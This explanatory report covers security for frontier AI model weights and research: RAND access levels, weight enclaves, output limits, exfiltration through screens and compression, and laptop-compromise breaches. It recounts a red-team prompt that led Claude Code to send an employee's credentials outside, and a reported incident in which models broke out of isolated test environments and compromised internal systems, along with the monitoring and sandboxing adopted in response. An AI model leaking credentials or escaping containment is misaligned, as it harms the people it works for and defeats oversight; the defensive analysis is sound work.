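A company at RAND's second security level can keep weights off laptops and still have a weak boundary around them. That level requires encryption, access controls and logs, but researchers may still copy the weights to another server for their own use, and the company may not know where all the copies are. The third level is the first to restrict weights to a few centrally managed locations and stop employees from making further copies.

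OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, multi-factor login, approval by several people, monitoring and detailed logs among its protections for unreleased weights. McKay reports that in 2024 the company also used private network links and limits on outbound traffic. Most of these measures control who gets access and record that access. It is harder to design limits on what an approved person, or a program running under that person's name, can do after gaining access.

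### RAND's three ways to work with weights

At the third level, RAND rules out direct reading of the weights even for authorised users, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Users must instead work through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests three kinds of interface and lets a company's security team reject some or add others.

With **reviewed narrow interfaces**, the security team approves a small set of functions, and nothing else can access the weights. For ordinary use, the function accepts text and returns the model's answer. For fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), RAND proposes a pair of functions that researchers can use without seeing the weights. One runs the model forwards, taking in numbers that represent some text and returning the output of the last layer. The other runs the calculation backwards, as training does, taking in how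 the final output should change and returning the corresponding changes for the input.

Reviewing these functions is harder than checking that none of them copies the file. If a function returns one weight at a time, a user can still copy the model by calling it billions of times. RAND also warns against letting users both supply their own formula for scoring the model's errors and see the resulting score, since an engineer could extract the weights this way.

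**Arbitrary code behind an output limit.** Researchers may run any code they like on a protected server, but they can take data out only slowly. In RAND's example, one connection accepts code and data, and another returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. The limit protects the weights only if they are far larger than anything a researcher needs to take out. An hour's allowance would fit ten copies of a 1,000-line script but only a few screenshots, so a researcher could not use a virtual desktop running on that server. RAND would give at most 100 people this kind of access.

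**An isolated room.** Engineers can read the weights freely on a computer or network with no outside connection. The company disables USB, Bluetooth and every other external link, and guards stop phones and storage devices from entering or leaving. The method relies on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper. RAND finds it promising for the most flexible work but expensive and hard to scale, and would limit it to 50 people. Researchers have to go to the room, so thin clients have no role.

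RAND allows at most 20 people to make a full copy of the weights, for example to set up a new data centre. Several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each copy.

#### Tools that fit none of them

RAND says that many current ways of working satisfy none of the three, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, because they give full access to the weights. An interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside a model, might load one in an interactive notebook, stop it halfway through its calculation, inspect the numbers in one layer, change a few and run it again. She often doesn't know which numbers she will want until she has seen the previous ones, so a security team would struggle to write a narrow interface for her in advance.

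She could probably run the same software behind an output limit, but she would need to do the whole analysis on the protected server and take away only a chart or a short table. If each layer of a model produces 10,000 numbers for every token, or piece of a word, one layer's numbers for a 1,000-token text take up about 20 megabytes. Exporting them at 400 kilobytes an hour would take 50 hours.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these restrictions. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered output limits extremely useful and not much of a burden in practice, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. These views come from interviews and workshops, which can show where experienced people disagree but can't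 settle how much a given limit would slow research. RAND thinks better interfaces reduce the disagreement over how many people should have access, since a company can let more people use a model if few of them can copy it.

At the fourth level, the company has to enforce the output limit in hardware on every network connection out of the protected system. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service could not meet these conditions.

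### Weight enclaves

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025 that works with security engineers from leading AI companies, has proposed a stricter design for the fifth level. The design, published as a preliminary draft in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), starts with a network that is isolated from all outside networks and that staff can enter only from specially built facilities. Inside it are *weight enclaves*, smaller isolated zones that contain the only machines with direct access to the most sensitive models.

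Training, fine-tuning, interpretability work and the everyday running of these models all take place inside an enclave, whose machines run only programs on an approved list. Before adding a program to the list, the company must test it and sign it cryptographically, which lets the machines verify that nobody has altered it since. The draft prohibits interactive coding environments inside enclaves, so an interpretability researcher who normally works in a notebook would have to write each program outside, submit it for testing and signing, and wait for the results.

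Compared with RAND's third level, this design combines code review with an output limit and gives up the freedom to run arbitrary code near the weights. The cap on outgoing data is physical, so it should hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how low to set it. They suggest ways to stay under the cap, such as summarising results before sending them out and discarding the reasoning text a model produces before its answer.

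Experiments run outside the enclaves, in the wider isolated network, where researchers can test code that has not been through full human review. Thiergart and colleagues are thinking particularly of automated research. A powerful model inside an enclave could design an experiment, and a confined machine outside, with few privileges, would run the code. A weaker model could write the code from the powerful model's plan. This keeps untested code away from the weights and suits experiments such as training a small model from scratch. An experiment that has to alter the powerful model still needs approved code in the enclave.

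The draft acknowledges a gap in signing. An attacker might combine several approved, individually harmless operations into a sequence that extracts the weights, and current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. One possible remedy is for the chip to accept operations only in an approved order. Another is to merge many small operations into a few large ones and check those as a whole. Whether either is practical for training or interpretability is an open question.

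The design could also restrict where a company trains its models. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network. Any transfer too large for the output limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that these rules may make training across several sites infeasible.

Enclaves protect algorithmic insights less than they protect weights. The code and results that reveal a new technique are mostly in the wider network, where many more people can read them, and an output limit set for terabytes of weights would not stop a page of text from leaving. The draft relies on the outer network's isolation, its guarded buildings and staff vetting to protect insights.

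### Coding agents in the workspace

By 2026, the researcher often shares her workspace with AI coding agents. An agent can read files, run commands and open connections. Unless restricted, it can use any credential available to her own programs. It can also keep working after she closes her laptop. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

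In February 2026, one of Anthropic's security testers persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, but one of its setup steps told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Filters that look for malicious instructions in web pages or files were of little use because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files an agent can read and the addresses it can contact would have stopped the theft. A thin client would not have protected the same credentials if they had been in a remote workspace.

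Asking the user to approve each action is a weak substitute for such limits. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Requests fell by 84% when it ran Claude Code in a sandbox that allows changes only in the project folder and blocks network access by default.

In May 2026, OpenAI described similar controls on its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent (OpenAI, 2026). Codex can write only to approved folders and needs approval to connect to unfamiliar addresses. A second AI model approves some low-risk requests so that people have fewer to review. The operating system's secure store holds the login credentials. OpenAI also records the user's prompts, the agent's actions and each approval, because ordinary security logs show that a file changed but not why. This record helps investigators distinguish an agent's mistake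 from an attack.

If an agent uses the researcher's full login, the company can't cut off the agent without also cutting off the researcher. Claude Cowork avoids this by using a separate session token for the agent. In a research workspace, such a token could let an agent edit one project and start small test runs without giving it access to the weights.

### OpenAI's changes in August 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, the company's models broke out of the isolated environments where it was testing their hacking skills and compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. The incident showed that a breach of a remote research environment can start inside it.

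OpenAI first responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed these workloads one by one before letting them resume. On 7 August it announced isolated testing environments and monitoring of every use of its forthcoming Astra model as an agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI published a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and a technical report later that month added detail.

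The largest changes are to network access. OpenAI had already blocked the workloads in the incident from connecting directly to the internet, but the block did not help once they could exploit a shared service that was connected. The company is now restricting its research clusters to approved outside addresses and closing indirect routes through shared services and private links. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet even indirectly, except through a service that supplies cached copies of material for specific tasks. Separate firewalls back up the network gateways, and further controls should prevent a workload from changing its own network rules.

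OpenAI now requires risky code written by models to run inside virtual machines, with independent network restrictions at the virtual machine and at the cluster. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that such code can still reach. It has also reduced *standing privileges*, which are permissions that people or programs hold even when they don't need them. It now monitors the management plane as well, so that investigators can see changes to accounts, permissions and network settings. OpenAI assumes that an attacker will eventually take over a workload, a service or a whole machine, and these measures are meant to stop the attacker from getting any further.

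OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to continually attack these defences, and it has expanded automated monitoring of models that use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The changes delayed work and required more computing power. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in mid-August many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. Monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI has described its new network restrictions in some depth but has said much less about the weight boundary. In its 26 August post, it mentions further controls on access to model weights without specifying them.

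## How much can leave through the screen

Network filters control what a remote workspace sends to the internet, but the workspace also sends an image of the screen to its user. An administrator can turn off the clipboard, shared drives and file transfer, but researchers still have to see their work, and anyone who can see the screen can record it with software on the laptop or a camera. How much this matters depends mostly on whether the person recording wants terabytes of weights, perhaps ten megabytes of research code, or a single idea.

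### The capacity of a display

A display is a communication channel, and its raw capacity is easy to calculate:

width × height × bits per pixel × frames per second

A full-HD screen has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. At 24 bits of colour per pixel and 30 frames a second, it can display about 1.5 gigabits a second, or a terabyte in an hour and a half. The usable rate is at least hundreds of times lower.

Most of the loss comes from compression, which pixel streaming needs because few home connections could carry 1.5 gigabits a second. If a virtual desktop uses 5 megabits a second, a reasonable allowance for office work with some scrolling and video, the laptop still draws 1.5 gigabits of pixels every second, but it builds them from only 5 megabits of new information. A recording of the screen therefore can't capture data from the workspace faster than 5 megabits a second, regardless of the camera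 or encoding.

Compression also discards fine detail. *CyberEye* (Wei, 2022) tested a virtual desktop and found that pure black and pure white pixels came back slightly grey. A film viewer wouldn't notice, but a zip file with one wrong bit may not open, so anyone sending files through the screen has to use much of the picture for redundant data. This makes the display a poor channel for weights, but it still works very well for a page of notes because readable text survives compression much better.

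A camera adds its own errors, and *A Systematic Scheme for Measuring the Performance of the Display-Camera Channel* (Chen and Mow, 2015) lists the main causes. The screen's pixel grid interferes with the sensor's, producing wavy bands called moiré. Most phone sensors read a picture row by row, so a flickering backlight shows up as dark stripes. Autofocus settles on a slightly different distance each time, and hands shake. Moving the camera by 3 centimetres or tilting it by 2 degrees changed performance significantly.

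Errors also make some published speeds misleading. *DeepLight* (2021), which describes a system for sending hidden data from a screen to a phone, gives the example of a screen that transmits 2 megabits a second. A receiver that guessed every bit at random would get half of them right. Its "raw throughput" would be 1 megabit a second, but it would recover almost none of the message.

### Published measurements

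Wei moved files out of a Citrix virtual desktop, hosted in a data centre about 2,000 kilometres away, by displaying them as images that the receiving computer recorded. The largest file, a 5,128-kilobyte archive, took just under 30 minutes, at about 23 kilobits a second. That is roughly 1/65,000 of the display's raw capacity. The recording was about 750 times the size of the archive. In a December 2024 test by the security company Mandiant, reported by Security Affairs, data passed through a streamed web browser at about 438 bytes (3.5 kilobits) a second, partly because poor picture quality cut the amount each image could carry by a quarter.

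Tests without a remote desktop have transferred data much faster. *libcimbar*, a free software project, reaches 850 kilobits a second between an ordinary monitor and a phone camera. *Pixnet*, Perli's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports up to 12 megabits a second at a distance of 10 metres. That is more than the 5-megabit desktop stream can carry, so with equipment this good the bottleneck would be the stream, not the camera.

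At the other extreme, *BRIGHTNESS* (2020) describes software that sends data by changing the screen's colours too slightly and quickly for the user to see, while a camera 6 metres away records the changes. This method sent 5 bits a second from a 19-inch screen. At that speed, a 1,000-line script would take about 18 hours, but a 20-character password would take about half a minute.

The testers wanted their tests to work and usually had good conditions, so a thief in a hurry might do worse. But Wei's figure comes from one person's proof of concept, and a well-funded team could probably do much better, so a company planning its defences should assume that an attacker can use the stream's full 5 megabits a second.

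### A terabyte of weights

RAND advises companies to assume that 4 bits per weight are enough for decent performance. A thief could therefore shrink a model that takes up 1 terabyte at 16 bits per weight to 250 gigabytes. Copying it out would take about 4.6 days at 5 megabits a second, or about 71 years at 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example of an output limit.

RAND's study contains a slip here that could mislead someone who copies the number into a design. It describes 400 kilobytes an hour as "about 100 bits per second", but the correct figure is about 890 bits. (In bytes, 100 a second would be roughly right.)

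The same passage suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month and capping the number of accounts with a quota at, for example, 50. At that rate, one researcher would need about 21 years to take out 250 gigabytes, but all 50 accounts together could do it in five months. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an attacker who took over the system that manages their accounts could use all 50 quotas without their cooperation.

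These quotas also conflict with RAND's own rule of thumb of keeping total output below roughly 1% of the weights' size per year. Fifty full quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. RAND also recommends treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is, because thieves may find new ways to compress it and because a quarter of some models might be dangerous by itself. For a terabyte model, that lowers the limit to about 1 gigabyte a year for everyone combined, which one researcher could use up with a single month's quota.

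Newer research suggests that even a tenfold margin may be too small. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that ordinary compression has to leave a model ready to run, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to about 1.15 bits per weight, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to train the original. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. They put the compression at 16 times and think up to 100 times is achievable.

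The evidence for the higher figure is weaker because the experiments measured performance only on small models. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, which suggests but doesn't prove that the repaired model would work well. However, larger models seemed easier to compress, and frontier models are far larger than any of those tested.

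The table applies these sizes to the terabyte model. The column for 50 accounts assumes that they use their quotas at a steady pace.

| Size of the stolen copy | Desktop stream, 5 Mbit/s | Wei's measured rate, 23 kbit/s | 50 accounts, 1 GB a month each | Output limit, 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 GB (4 bits per weight) | 4.6 days | 2.8 years | 5 months | 71 years |
| 62.5 GB (compressed 16 times) | 28 hours | 8 months | 5 weeks | 18 years |
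| 10 GB (compressed 100 times) | 4.4 hours | 6 weeks | 6 days | 2.9 years |

Slowing a thief down helps mainly because it gives the company more time to notice. Brown and colleagues model this by assuming that the defender has the same chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1%, a thief who needs 4.6 days succeeds about 95% of the time, one who needs five months about 22% of the time, and one who needs 18 years essentially never. In practice the daily chance varies, since an attacker who survives the first month may have found a blind spot and be safe for years. A limit is of little use without monitoring, because a thief who has no chance of being detected can take as long as the theft requires.

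### Where the output limit belongs

A company would have to cut the desktop stream by a factor of about 5,600 to bring it down to 400 kilobytes an hour. Even Wei's slow transfer ran at about 26 times that limit. A usable desktop stream is therefore far too fast to protect weights by itself.

The limit has to be at the weight boundary, on the connection out of the machines that can read the weights. If at most 400 kilobytes an hour can pass from those machines to the researcher's workspace, her desktop can run at full speed, because her screen can't show weights that never reached the workspace. The same limit applies to weights leaving the workspace by any other route, including its network connection.

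Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that model weights are much larger than most of what defenders protect, such as emails or source code. A limit on outgoing data low enough to keep emails or source code from leaving would stop all useful work.

Servers that answer customers are harder to limit. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that a company can't set the limit below the amount of data it has to send its customers. At 100 gigabytes a day, their example, the 250-gigabyte copy could leave in two and a half days, so a company should not give a research server the same limit as a customer-facing one just because both hold the same model. They propose compressing the text that customers receive, which lets the company lower the limit.

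Any output limit protects small models less well than large ones. Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls where a model isn't much larger than the outputs people need, and RAND warns that output limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. A two-gigabyte experimental model could pass through a 5-megabit-per-second desktop stream in under an hour. At 400 kilobytes an hour, it would take about seven months, or under two months if the weights were compressed to 4 bits each.

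### Ten megabytes of code

Code is small enough to leave through a screen as ordinary text. A 10-megabyte codebase has about 250,000 lines at 40 characters a line. A screen with two files side by side in small type shows roughly 125 lines, or 5 kilobytes, so the codebase fills about 2,000 screens. At two screens a second, someone could scroll through it in about 17 minutes, or about 42 minutes with an ordinary window of 50 lines.

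Scrolling at this speed moves about 80 kilobits of text a second, more than three times Wei's rate, and needs no special software in the workspace. The recording is imperfect because on a slow connection some screens wouldn't sharpen before the next one appeared, and because text-recognition software misreads characters. A single misread character can stop a program from running, but a programmer or a coding model can repair most such errors. A competitor who wants to know how the training system works doesn't need the code to run.

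An output limit designed for weights would not prevent this either. At 400 kilobytes an hour, 10 megabytes takes 25 hours. A much lower limit would stop developers from reading the code they work on.

A remote development environment still helps against theft through the screen, because the thief has to open thousands of files on a system where the company can log each one. If each researcher can open only the repositories she needs, the thief may not be able to reach the others.

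### Twelve pages at TSMC

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list observable screens as one way algorithmic insights can leak. A company can't fix this by lowering the display's capacity, because a screen that can show one legible page can show an insight. The clearest recent example comes from chipmaking, where the secrets are also techniques that a few pages can explain.

In April 2026, a court in Taiwan sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former engineer at the chipmaker TSMC, to ten years in prison. He had left to work for Tokyo Electron, which supplies TSMC with manufacturing equipment. Domino Theory's *Former TSMC Engineer Gets 10 Years for Chip Secrets Theft*, which draws on the court's summary of the facts, reports that Chen met a former colleague in an external meeting room at TSMC's headquarters in August 2023. The colleague opened a file about the company's 2-nanometre process on his business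 laptop and let Chen photograph it with his phone. In May 2025, Chen visited another TSMC employee, Ko Yi-ping, at home. Ko opened a secret file remotely on his laptop, and Chen photographed it.

Keeping that file off Ko's laptop would not have helped, since Chen only needed to see it. All About Industries' *TSMC Espionage*, which relies on a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that the material filled twelve pages. Prosecutors quoted by Taipei Times (2026) said it included trade secrets about etching equipment that Tokyo Electron could use to evaluate and improve its own machines. Good Morning America reported that the judge believed Chen had used his relationships with former colleagues to get the secrets. The people who opened the files for him already had access, so he could get these pictures without breaking into anything.

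TrendForce, citing the same Taiwanese newspaper, reported that TSMC employees had repeatedly logged in from home to view confidential 2-nanometre data, each time for exactly three minutes. The pattern eventually triggered an internal investigation, and TSMC went to the authorities in July 2025, almost two years after the meeting at headquarters. Someone who logged in only once, for an ordinary length of time, might not have been noticed.

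### Watermarks, capture blocking and the phone camera

Several remote desktop products can print a *watermark* across the screen, typically with the user's name or a session number and the time. The watermark also appears in photographs of the screen, which probably discourages some people from taking them. But the company can read it only if it obtains the photograph, and a competitor who uses stolen photographs privately has no reason to publish them. Someone can also avoid the watermark by retyping an idea in their own words.

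A watermark can also point to the wrong person. Domino Theory describes a third TSMC employee who used an unsuspecting colleague's password to open sensitive files and sent Chen pictures of them. A watermark based on the login would have identified the colleague instead.

Hidden watermarks are less distracting than visible ones, and a thief is less likely to crop them out. *Revelio* (2025), a system that hides data in on-screen video, shows that a camera recording can preserve changes the viewer can't see. However, its software needs several consecutive frames, typically 8 to 15, and was trained on pictures of 27- to 65-inch screens that filled most of the camera's view. Reading the data from a single crooked photograph of a laptop would be harder. *Revelio* is also meant for viewers who want to receive the data, whereas a thief may try to destroy the watermark by blurring, shrinking or re-photographing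 the picture.

A company can also watermark the weights. Brown and colleagues tested ways to hide a mark in them so that the owner can later show where a stolen model came from. They found that this took few resources and was reasonably robust, and they preferred it to making models harder to compress or harder for an attacker to find. Like a mark on the screen, it helps with the investigation after a theft but doesn't prevent the theft.

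*Capture blocking* prevents some recording. The connection program has the laptop's operating system blank out the remote window in screenshots and screen recordings. This stops employees from saving screenshots out of habit and legitimate software from storing pictures of the work. It would also have interfered with Wei's test, which used an ordinary screen recorder. The protection depends on the operating system enforcing the block, so it is much less reliable once malware controls the laptop. Blocking can also be inconvenient because staff can't share the window in a video call, and if a company allows exceptions for meetings, the window can be recorded again.

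Monitoring the desktop's network traffic can't do much alone, because the stream is encrypted and, from outside, half an hour of encoded data looks much like half an hour of video. Wei claims that the method triggers no alarms. This may be true of antivirus programs and firewalls but is too strong in general, because a company also controls the workspace at the other end of the connection. There it can see that someone has run an unfamiliar program, played a video that looks like static, or opened 2,000 files in a quarter of an hour. Thiergart and colleagues recommend analysing traffic patterns and looking for hidden data around weight enclaves, but only in addition to the fixed limit.

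A *privacy filter* is a plastic sheet that darkens the screen for anyone looking from the side. It is cheap and useful on a train, where the threat is a stranger in the next seat. Without one, a camera can capture the screen from a wide range of angles, since Perli's system worked at viewing angles as wide as 120 degrees. The filter doesn't stop the user, or someone directly behind them, from capturing what is on the screen.

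An employee can photograph the screen with a phone, and these controls do little to stop algorithmic insights from leaking that way. Capture blocking doesn't affect a phone, a privacy filter doesn't affect someone sitting in front of the screen, and traffic monitoring has nothing to detect when a researcher opens a page she is allowed to read. Only the watermark still helps, and only if the picture is found. Code is better protected, because although a phone can film 17 minutes of scrolling, the scrolling leaves a record in the workspace. Weights are better protected still. At *libcimbar*'s speed, the 250-gigabyte copy would take 27 days of continuous filming, and with an output limit at the weight boundary, the workspace would have almost nothing to display.

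A company that wants to keep cameras away from its most sensitive material has to control the room as well as the laptop. Thiergart and colleagues would ban cameras, microphones and all wireless devices from areas where people can reach the protected network. RAND warns that it may become harder over time to be sure that nobody is carrying a digital device. Such rules are expensive, and they rule out letting people open the same material at home. Ko's laptop was in his own house, where no guard could have taken Chen's phone. TSMC could have prevented that photograph by blocking access to the file outside its offices, or by not giving Ko access at all.

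## When the laptop itself is compromised

Chen had to be in the room to photograph Ko's screen. Malware on Ko's laptop could have let someone in another country capture the same images and open more files. A remote workspace acts on whatever keystrokes and clicks arrive from the laptop, whether a person or a program produced them. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because malware on the laptop can read the screen after the laptop decrypts it and the keystrokes before the laptop encrypts them. Rubery, a Google engineer who works on protecting logins, points out that on desktop operating systems local malware can generally access anything the browser can.

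A remote session is therefore only as trustworthy as the device that controls it. What an attacker does with that device determines how much they get and how likely the company is to notice.

### Recording keystrokes

A keylogger is malware that records what the user types. It captures passwords and one-time login codes, although the codes expire within a minute or so. It also captures commands, messages to colleagues and prompts to an AI coding assistant. It does not record pasted text or anything the remote machine displays. The recording is easy to hide in a laptop's ordinary network traffic, because even eight hours of continuous typing at 40 words a minute produces only about 100 kilobytes.

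A stolen password works until someone changes it, which may be long after the company has cleaned the laptop. The company can't detect keystroke recording from the remote side because the keystrokes arrive as usual. Its first chance to detect the theft is when the thief tries to log in from another computer, and a second factor should stop that attempt. But many services skip the second factor on a device they have seen before. *Simple But Not Secure* (2024) identified 180 websites with a "remember this device" feature, which often depends on a cookie, a small file that the website stores in the browser. A thief who has both the password and that cookie doesn't need the second factor.

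### Recording the screen

Malware can also take screenshots of the remote session. The attacker then sees the code, charts and documents that the researcher opens, but only once she opens them and only while the malware remains on the laptop.

Malware that takes a screenshot every ten seconds collects 2,880 in an eight-hour day. If it extracts the text from them on the laptop and sends only that, it sends less than 15 megabytes a day, even if every screenshot shows a new screen full of code.

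Malware that watches an employee's normal work leaves no extra record in the remote workspace, unlike an employee who scrolls through a whole codebase. Security software on the laptop has the best chance of catching it. Recording the screen over a long period works best for stealing algorithmic insights, since a researcher is likely to display her best ideas sooner or later.

### Stealing session tokens

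Malware can copy a session token from the browser's files or memory and send it to the attacker, who can then continue the session on another computer without needing a password or second factor. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group that develops security key standards, considers this a growing threat, partly because better login methods have made phishing less effective.

*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) reports that cookies often last a long time and that criminals bundle, trade and sell the access these cookies provide. Whoever enters a company's systems may therefore have had no part in infecting the laptop.

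Token theft leaves more signs the company can detect than recording does. The session moves to a new address or an unfamiliar device, or appears in two places at once. Attackers can hide some of these signs by routing their traffic through a commercial VPN, which conceals its origin. *MFAz* (2025), a proposal for checking users against their past behaviour, describes attackers who knock the real user offline so that the session never appears in two places at once. Tokens can also leak from the gateway, even if the laptop is clean.

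### Acting inside a live session

Finally, the attacker can work through the laptop after the researcher has logged in, without stealing the token. The malware sends its own commands over the open connection, perhaps while she is away from her desk. It can open any repository and start any job that she can, so the attacker no longer has to wait for her to display something interesting.

This access ends when she disconnects or shuts down the laptop, and resumes when she next logs in. The attacker can make it last longer by planting something in the workspace, for instance in the home folder, which carries over to each fresh copy of the workspace. Replacing the laptop would not remove what was planted.

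An attacker who controls the laptop connects to the remote environment from the right address and device, with a valid login. Only the attacker's behaviour can look unusual, such as a burst of downloads, a command the user never runs, or an attempt to do something the user's account doesn't allow.

### LastPass in 2022

LastPass makes a password manager, which keeps customers' passwords in an encrypted vault. In August 2022, attackers compromised the computers of two LastPass engineers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later fined LastPass's British subsidiary £1.2 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives an account of the events with dates, based largely on the company's own letters.

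The first engineer had a company MacBook and worked in a cloud-based development environment, much as staff at a remote-only AI company would. The attacker took control of the laptop, waited for the engineer to complete the multi-factor login, and then entered the environment as that engineer. BetaNews' *LastPass reveals details of August hack* (2022) reported that the attacker had access for four days. The attacker took 14 of about 200 code repositories. Some contained unencrypted credentials, and one contained an encrypted key to the backups of the customer database.

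LastPass noticed the intrusion on 11 August, when the impersonated account tried to change access permissions without authorization; the impersonation itself had not triggered an alert. The company never found out how the attacker got onto the laptop, because the attacker had covered their tracks and a scheduled operating system upgrade happened at the same time.

The attacker also needed a second key to decrypt the backup key, and a cloud access key, before they could use it. Four senior engineers kept the decryption key in their work vaults. On 12 August, the attacker got into one engineer's home computer through the outdated media software and installed a keylogger. The keylogger captured the engineer's master password, which opened both the personal and work vaults because the engineer had linked them, as was common at LastPass. The attacker used a stolen trusted-device cookie to get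 past the second authentication factor.

Replacing a stolen credential does little good if the thief can read the place where its owner stores the new one. LastPass then replaced its cloud access keys between 16 and 18 August, but the attacker could still open the engineer's vault and exported its contents on 20 August.

The attacker downloaded the backups between 19 August and 22 September. The first alert came on 15 October, again because the attacker tried something outside the account's normal activity. It went to a mailing list where all but one recipient worked for LastPass's former sister business, and LastPass's security team didn't hear of it until 2 November. By then the attacker had taken data on 1.6 million British customers, including names, email addresses and encrypted vaults. Toubba (2023), LastPass's chief executive at the time, wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended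 Actions* that the attacker also had a database of the secrets that generate some customers' login codes, and the key to decrypt it.

Accounts differ slightly on the second factor. LastPass's support page, quoted in IT Business' *Senior LastPass developer's home computer hacked*, described the keylogger capturing the password after the engineer had passed multi-factor authentication. The later ICO account adds the stolen cookie. In both accounts, the engineer had a second factor and the attacker didn't have to break it.

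The ICO concluded that LastPass should have allowed such vaults to open only on company-managed devices. This restriction would probably have stopped this keylogger, but the ICO conceded that it would not have removed the risk, since the first engineer was using a company laptop.

### CircleCI in December 2022

CircleCI runs a service that automatically builds and tests other companies' software, so it stores many of their credentials. According to the company, malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022, and the antivirus software did not detect it. The malware stole the cookie for a single sign-on session, which gives access to many company systems through one login. The engineer had already completed two-factor authentication, so the attacker could impersonate them remotely without completing it again.

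The engineer's job included creating access tokens for the production systems that serve customers. The attacker used this privilege to explore these systems on 19 December and copied customers' keys and tokens on 22 December. The stolen data was encrypted on disk, but the attacker also extracted the encryption keys from a running program.

A CircleCI customer noticed suspicious activity on its GitHub account and reported it on 29 December. CircleCI closed the engineer's access on 4 January, 19 days after the infection, and asked every customer to replace the secrets they had stored with CircleCI. Fewer than five customers had reported break-ins to their other systems when CircleCI published its account of the incident. CircleCI couldn't check for these break-ins itself because the stolen keys opened systems belonging to others.

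Both companies kept the valuable data off the laptop. At CircleCI, one engineer's session gave access to customers' secrets across the service, so the attacker stole far more than a stolen hard drive would have exposed.

### Developers' laptops in 2025 and 2026

The most expensive case since then involved Safe, which makes software that lets several people jointly control cryptocurrency. Safe reported in March 2025 that attackers had compromised a developer's Mac on 4 February and hijacked the developer's cloud session tokens to get around multi-factor authentication. On 19 February they altered the code of Safe's website. Two days later, staff at the exchange Bybit used the site to approve what looked like a routine transfer, and Bybit lost about $1.5 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

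Malware can also arrive inside third-party code, as it did at OpenAI in the TanStack attack of May 2026. Developers install it constantly, so their laptops are harder to keep free of malware than an accountant's. Moving third-party code into a remote workspace removes one source of infection from the laptop, provided developers stop running that code locally.

### Working from the more trusted device

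The UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls the underlying mistake "browse-up". Its 2019 paper *Security architecture anti-patterns* defines this as administering a system from a device that is less trusted than the system itself. If a company can't trust a device, it can't trust anything it administers from that device.

Companies often try to fix this with a *jump box*, a machine that every administrator has to connect through. The British agency calls it a misconception that a jump box adds trust. It can record what administrators do and reduce the number of services exposed to the outside, but malware on the administrator's device can still hijack the remote desktop or command-line session, even with two-factor login. A gateway in front of remote workspaces has the same limitation.

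The agency treats any device used to browse the web or read external email as untrusted, which would include most researchers' laptops. The paper is about administrators, who can change a whole system. Its reasoning also applies to ordinary researchers, but they usually have less power, and the damage is limited to what their accounts can reach.

The recommended alternative is "browse-down", in which the user starts from a clean device and does risky things, such as reading email, in a virtual machine or on a separate remote machine. This reverses the usual thin-client arrangement. Many companies put the valuable code on the remote machine and leave email and web browsing on the laptop, where an infection can reach the session with the code. Under browse-down, they would move email and web browsing off the laptop first.

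Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* gives a more general version, the *clean source principle*, which requires everything that controls a system to be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. This is necessary because an attacker who controls one system also controls whatever that system controls. For a remote workspace, the chain of control includes the laptop, the login service, the session broker and the tools that update each of them.

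Microsoft allows one exception, for personal and partner devices used in ordinary office work, because the data is worth less. It refuses to extend this to sensitive roles. Some vendors of access-management products claim that their software makes up for a weaker device, and Microsoft disagrees, citing its experience of investigating break-ins. (Microsoft sells competing products, but the British agency reached much the same conclusion about jump boxes.)

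A *privileged access workstation* is a locked-down computer used only for sensitive tasks. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* describes blocking email and web browsing on it and giving its user a second computer and account for everything else. Microsoft admits this is inconvenient. The Stanford laboratory considered a two-computer scheme in 1999 and rejected it for its business staff.

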